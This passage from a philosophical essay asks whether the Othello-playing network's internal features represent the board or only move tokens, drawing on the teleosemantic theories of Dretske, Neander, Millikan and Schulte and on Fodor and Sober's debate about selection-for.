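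Cojocariu also argues that "causal ancestry is not causal coupling". If you remove the fly, the frog's detector stops responding. A language model has no such connection to the fires described in its training data. He imagines settlers who take a language model from Earth to Mars. Their use of words like "outside" and "storm" changes with their surroundings, but the model still suggests stepping outside for fresh air until someone trains it on new text.

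Coelho Mollo and Millière point out that people depend on indirect chains too. Most of us have never been near enriched uranium, but we can still have thoughts about it because we learned of it from others. They concede that language models depend on such chains completely, which is a substantial difference from the biological case.

Cojocariu's point about coupling is weaker for Othello than for text about fire, because the network can follow a game in progress. If Black plays D6 instead of C5, both the board and the activations change. Changing the rules after training would be like the move to Mars, since the network would keep predicting moves under the old rules. But a frog would also keep snapping if someone replaced the flies in its pond with pellets. The Mars example therefore shows that a system has stopped learning, not that its states were never about the world.

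Cojocariu's question about selection is harder to answer, because training penalizes the network for a mistake about the disc only when it affects a token prediction. He counts the Othello results as evidence of structural correspondence, but he thinks such correspondence comes too easily to connect a system to the world. He argues that a photograph of a cat preserves the structure of the scene, yet an AI-generated picture can look just the same without any cat having been there. Still, a photograph doesn't use its own structure to do anything, whereas editing the Othello network's encoded board changes its moves.

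Grindrod (2024), in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality*, objects to the argument from fine-tuning. He finds it odd that a "relatively marginal procedure" could be what makes a model's states about something, when most of the model's abilities come from pre-training. Coelho Mollo and Millière answer that whether a system's states have meaning doesn't depend on how impressive its abilities are, since many simple organisms have states with meaning. Whoever is right, the Othello network has had only the equivalent of pre-training, so the claim that its states are about the board has to rest on the more tentative argument from pre-training.

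Grindrod proposes that a model's words can be meaningful because they belong to a language that people already use, even if the model's internal states represent nothing. We could extend this to chess. If a network wrote "Bb5", the text would mean that a bishop moves to b5, because players use the notation that way. The network's output could then be about the board even if the function of its features concerned only tokens.

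### Fodor's objection and Sober's reply

The dispute assumes that when two properties always occur together, there is a fact about which one training selected for. Jerry Fodor denied this about evolution. He pointed out that "selected for" behaves like "believes" or "wants". Someone can want to meet the tallest person in the room without wanting to meet the richest, even if they are the same person. A breeder can select for one of two traits that always go together by having that one in mind, but evolution has no mind. Fodor allowed that laws about which traits succeed could also determine which trait was selected for, but he argued that there are no such laws, because whether a trait helps depends too much on its surroundings.

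Gradient descent seems to meet this demand better than evolution does, because it follows an exact rule for changing each weight. But that rule is not stated in terms of discs or *G*. We use those terms to describe what a great many small changes have in common. The researchers did have the board in mind, since they wanted to know whether the network would represent it, but the loss had no term for this.

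Sober replies to Fodor that selection for a property depends on what causes the selection, and that no mind is needed to tell the causes apart. His example is a toy that sorts balls by size, though it has no intentions. But the balls' size and colour go together only by accident, and it is less clear that the reply works when the properties must go together.

An example from geometry suggests that we can sometimes tell which of two properties a mechanism responds to, even when the two always occur together. A closed figure with straight sides has three corners exactly when it has three sides, and no exception is possible. Suppose that a machine sorts cardboard shapes by detecting corners by touch, and drops a shape into a box when it has counted three. The machine responds to the corners and never measures the sides. We can learn this by looking at how the machine works, without needing a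 shape that has three corners and four sides.

We can look at Othello in the same way. A program that generates random games keeps a board in its memory. It finds the legal moves on that board, picks one at random, adds it to the list and updates the board. Let *X* be the list so far, *B* the stored board (including whose turn it is) and *Y* the next move. Then

*P*(*Y* | *B*, *X*) = *P*(*Y* | *B*)

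so once we know the board, the earlier moves tell us nothing more about the next one. It is tempting to conclude that the board matters and the list doesn't. But the list determines the board, so it is also true that

*P*(*Y* | *B*, *X*) = *P*(*Y* | *X*)

and the frequencies in the training data don't favour either. What separates them is an intervention on the program. If an engineer changed one disc in the program's memory and left the list alone, the next move would be legal on the altered board, *B*′:

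*P*(*Y* | *X*, do(*B* = *B*′)) = *P*(*Y* | *B*′)

Here "do" means setting the board directly rather than waiting for moves to produce it. So the stored board causes the next move, and the list of moves matters only because it records how the board came about.

The link between list and board is therefore looser than the one between corners and sides, because it holds only while the program works properly. The link never broke in the training games, so the possibility of a break can't have affected the network's weights. But Sober holds that an experiment that breaks the link reveals which causes were at work all along.

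His reply therefore only partly succeeds. The disc helped to determine the tokens that the network had to predict, so it didn't merely accompany the moves, as a ball's colour accompanies its size. But the moves are causes too, since they produced both the board and the network's activations, and the feature couldn't have formed without them. Sober's distinction gives us no way to rank the disc and the moves, just as it gives us no way to rank the frog's food and the dark speck.

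### Proximal and distal causes

Philosophers have looked for a principle that would pick out the fly rather than the light it reflects. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the difficulty with Fred Dretske's example of ocean bacteria that contain tiny magnets. The magnets pull the bacteria towards magnetic north, and so down into sediment with little oxygen, where they thrive. The magnets indicate low oxygen *by* indicating north, so if selection favoured indicating one, it also favoured indicating the other. Even if the bacteria could also detect low oxygen by dim light, their state might just indicate "north or dim light".

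Dretske's solution was to require that a creature can keep learning new ways to detect the same thing, so that no fixed list of proximal signs could be what its state represents. An Othello network doesn't meet this requirement once training has stopped. *G* may be enormous, but it is finite, and the rules of the game fix its members in advance. Dretske's proposal therefore doesn't rule out the token reading.

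Suppose that selection favoured a system for producing a state in response to both a distal thing and a proximal one. On Karen Neander's account, the state represents the distal thing if responding to the proximal thing was a means of responding to the distal one, and not the reverse. A frog responds to patterns of light as a means of responding to small, dark, moving things, so on this account its state represents those things.

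The network responds to the token C5 because C5 turns the disc on D5, and that disc affects what White can play. This reason involves the board, but for Neander, responding to something means that it *causes* the response. A fly is already there when its light reaches the frog, whereas the black disc on D5 comes after the decision to play C5. That decision produces both the token and the disc, so the disc doesn't cause the token. Similarly, if you hear someone press a light switch in the next room and conclude that the light is on, you are probably right, even though the light didn't cause the click.

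So on Neander's theory, taken literally, the feature can't represent the disc that Black has just turned. It could represent something about the board before the move, since C5 was a legal opening only because D5 was white. It could also represent a disc that has stayed black for several turns and made some of the later moves possible. But it would be strange if the same feature represented the board only when the disc on D5 had kept its color long enough.

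Critics have objected to Neander's causal requirement for other reasons. One is that people judge distance partly from visual cues that correlate with distance but aren't caused by it. If we relax the requirement so that a system can respond to whatever its input reliably indicates, the board reading becomes much more plausible. The network responds to the moves in a way that was useful because of what they indicate about the discs.

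Peter Schulte thinks that Neander's theory is consistent but gives the wrong answer in some imaginary cases, and arguably in real ones involving smell. His alternative relies on perceptual constancy. A white page looks white in sunlight and in lamplight, although the light reaching the eye is very different. A mechanism that keeps a response steady through such changes seems to have the function of tracking the page, not the light.

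Similarly, the Othello network's feature for D5 should be the same after C5, C6, D6 as after D6, C6, C5, because the boards are the same. The network should also distinguish similar move lists that produce different boards. After C5, C4, F3, E6, the disc on D4 is white and the one on E5 is black. After C5, E6, F3, C4, those colours are swapped, although each player has played on the same squares. Linear probes read the board almost perfectly, so the network must usually get both kinds of case right.

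A defender of the token reading can answer that something about the tokens stays constant too, because the list always belongs to *G*. This is true, but *G* would be a strange proximal cause. We can describe the physical properties of the light at a frog's eye without mentioning flies, whereas the lists in *G* seem to have nothing in common that we could state briefly without describing what happens to the discs. Schulte's approach therefore gives some support to the board reading but doesn't prove it, since a property can be real even if it takes a very long time to describe.

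### What counts as success?

Ruth Millikan's theory explains a state's content by what the state had to correspond to for the part of the system that uses it to succeed in the normal way. Because the theory starts from what a state helps to achieve, the order of causes matters less. The Encyclopedia applies this to distal content by pointing out that neither light nor an image on the retina feeds a frog. In the Othello network, later layers use the feature for D5 to assign probabilities to moves. They do well when the feature matches the disc, because the program that picks the next move uses the disc to do so. The disc didn't cause the earlier tokens, but on Millikan's theory that makes no difference.

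Millikan also requires a systematic match, so that a given change in the state corresponds to a given change in the world. The board reading clearly meets this requirement better. Reversing the direction for one square corresponds to turning over one disc, but there is often no change to the list of moves that would match, as with the unreachable boards that Li and colleagues created by editing the activations. On the board reading, the edited activations represent a possible arrangement of discs, whereas on the token reading they indicate that the list belongs to several sets with no member in common. But these edits were made after training, so they are evidence of how the code works and only indirect evidence of what training selected it for.

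In *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, Iwan Williams argues that a structural match between a network and the world amounts to representation only if the network exploits the match in a way that explains its success at a task. Williams sees a difficulty for language models, which work only with text and so don't seem to perform the right kind of task.

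We could describe the Othello network's task as predicting the next token in a file or as naming a legal move. In random games, the best possible prediction gives equal probability to every legal move, so a network can't fully succeed at one task without succeeding at the other.

I don't think that training a network to predict tokens means its features concern only tokens. Suppose a weather forecaster earns money by predicting tomorrow's reading on a particular thermometer. Only the reading determines whether the prediction succeeds. But if the forecaster succeeds by keeping track of a cold front, we can't explain the success without mentioning the front, because the front causes the reading. The stored board plays the same part in Othello as the forecaster's tracking of the front.

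The answer depends largely on whether the world has to *define* success or only *explain* it. If we trained another network by having it play and rewarding it for finishing with more discs than its opponent, the board would define success. If representation requires this, the new network could represent the board and the original could not, even if they had the same features. Both could represent the board if it only has to explain success. Cojocariu seems to assume the stricter requirement when asking what training selects against, while Coelho Mollo and Millière need only the weaker one for their argument from pre-training.

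Coelho Mollo and Millière might not want to settle the matter so precisely. In the 2025 revision they dismiss metaphysical worries about whether content is determinate, because they treat theories of content as scientific tools for explaining behaviour. In their post they add that a network's states may not match human concepts at all. The code for "mine" and "yours" is a mild example, since it follows neither the colour of a disc nor any particular move. Their attitude is reasonable if the aim is to predict what the network will do, because both readings lead to the same predictions. It is less satisfactory if the aim is to find out what training selected for, which is a question about past causes.

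### Does a simulated board count as part of the world?

The board reading requires a board for features to track, and for most of the training data it isn't obvious where that board is. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* takes the network's internal model to be a model of the game's dynamics, meaning the rule for updating the board and the limits on legal moves. Such a rule is abstract. Two people can play Othello by post without owning a board, and for D5 to be black in their game is just for them to have made certain moves. In that sense the position isn't a separate cause of the moves, and a feature has nothing distal to track.

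The board in a program's memory, by contrast, is a physical state of a computer. It exists before the program picks the next move, and changing it would change the move. So a simulated board can be a distal cause, even though there are no discs. But this standard is generous, because a program that writes nested brackets may also keep a record of which brackets are still open. That record causes the next token in the same way, and few people would call it a world. This gives some support to Goldstein and Levinstein's remark that Othello is a kind of language. A stricter definition of "world" could require the state to have effects besides text. A wooden disc would meet that requirement because it reflects light and can fall on the floor, but the stored board may affect only tokens.

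The standard also makes a feature's function depend on how the data were produced. A second program might keep no board and copy its games at random from an enormous table of legal ones. If it happened to produce the same 20 million games, training from the same starting weights would produce exactly the same network. But no stored board would have caused the next token while the program was writing the games. Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that history can matter in this way. They hold that if an untrained network had the same weights as a trained one by luck, its states would represent nothing. The table is a less extreme case because someone had to apply the rules of Othello to make it, probably using a stored board.

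One difference with games on real boards is that people choose the moves. Their plans and habits can make the earlier moves useful for prediction even when we know the position. In that case, *P*(*Y* | *B*, *X*) no longer equals *P*(*Y* | *B*), as it did in the earlier equation.

The other difference is that a real board can depart from what the moves imply. Suppose that Black opens on C5 and forgets to turn the disc on D5 in 1% of games, and that nobody records the mistake. White then picks at random among the moves that are legal on the actual board. If D5 is black, these are C4, C6 and E6. If D5 is still white, they are B5, C4, D3, E6 and F5. The list so far is the same in both cases, so the network's activations are the same too. The best that it can do is to mix the two sets of moves in proportion to how likely they are:

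| White's reply | Best prediction after C5 |
|---|---|
| C4 or E6 | 33.2% each |
| C6 | 33.0% |
| B5, D3 or F5 | 0.2% each |

With this prediction, the average loss on White's reply is about 1.10 when the disc is black and 4.17 when it is white. The list is the same in both cases, so only the disc can explain the difference. Sober's method requires this separation between the disc and the list, which legal games never provide. The feature can now also be wrong about the board even when the network has made the best possible use of the moves.

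Mistakes like these would also let us apply Neander's principle. If White replies on D3, the disc on D5 must have been white, because D3 is illegal otherwise. The white disc is then a cause of the token, as a fly is a cause of the light that reaches a frog. A network that revised its encoded board after D3 would be responding to the disc in Neander's sense. The same would hold for a simulated board if the program sometimes failed to turn a disc and left no record of the failure.
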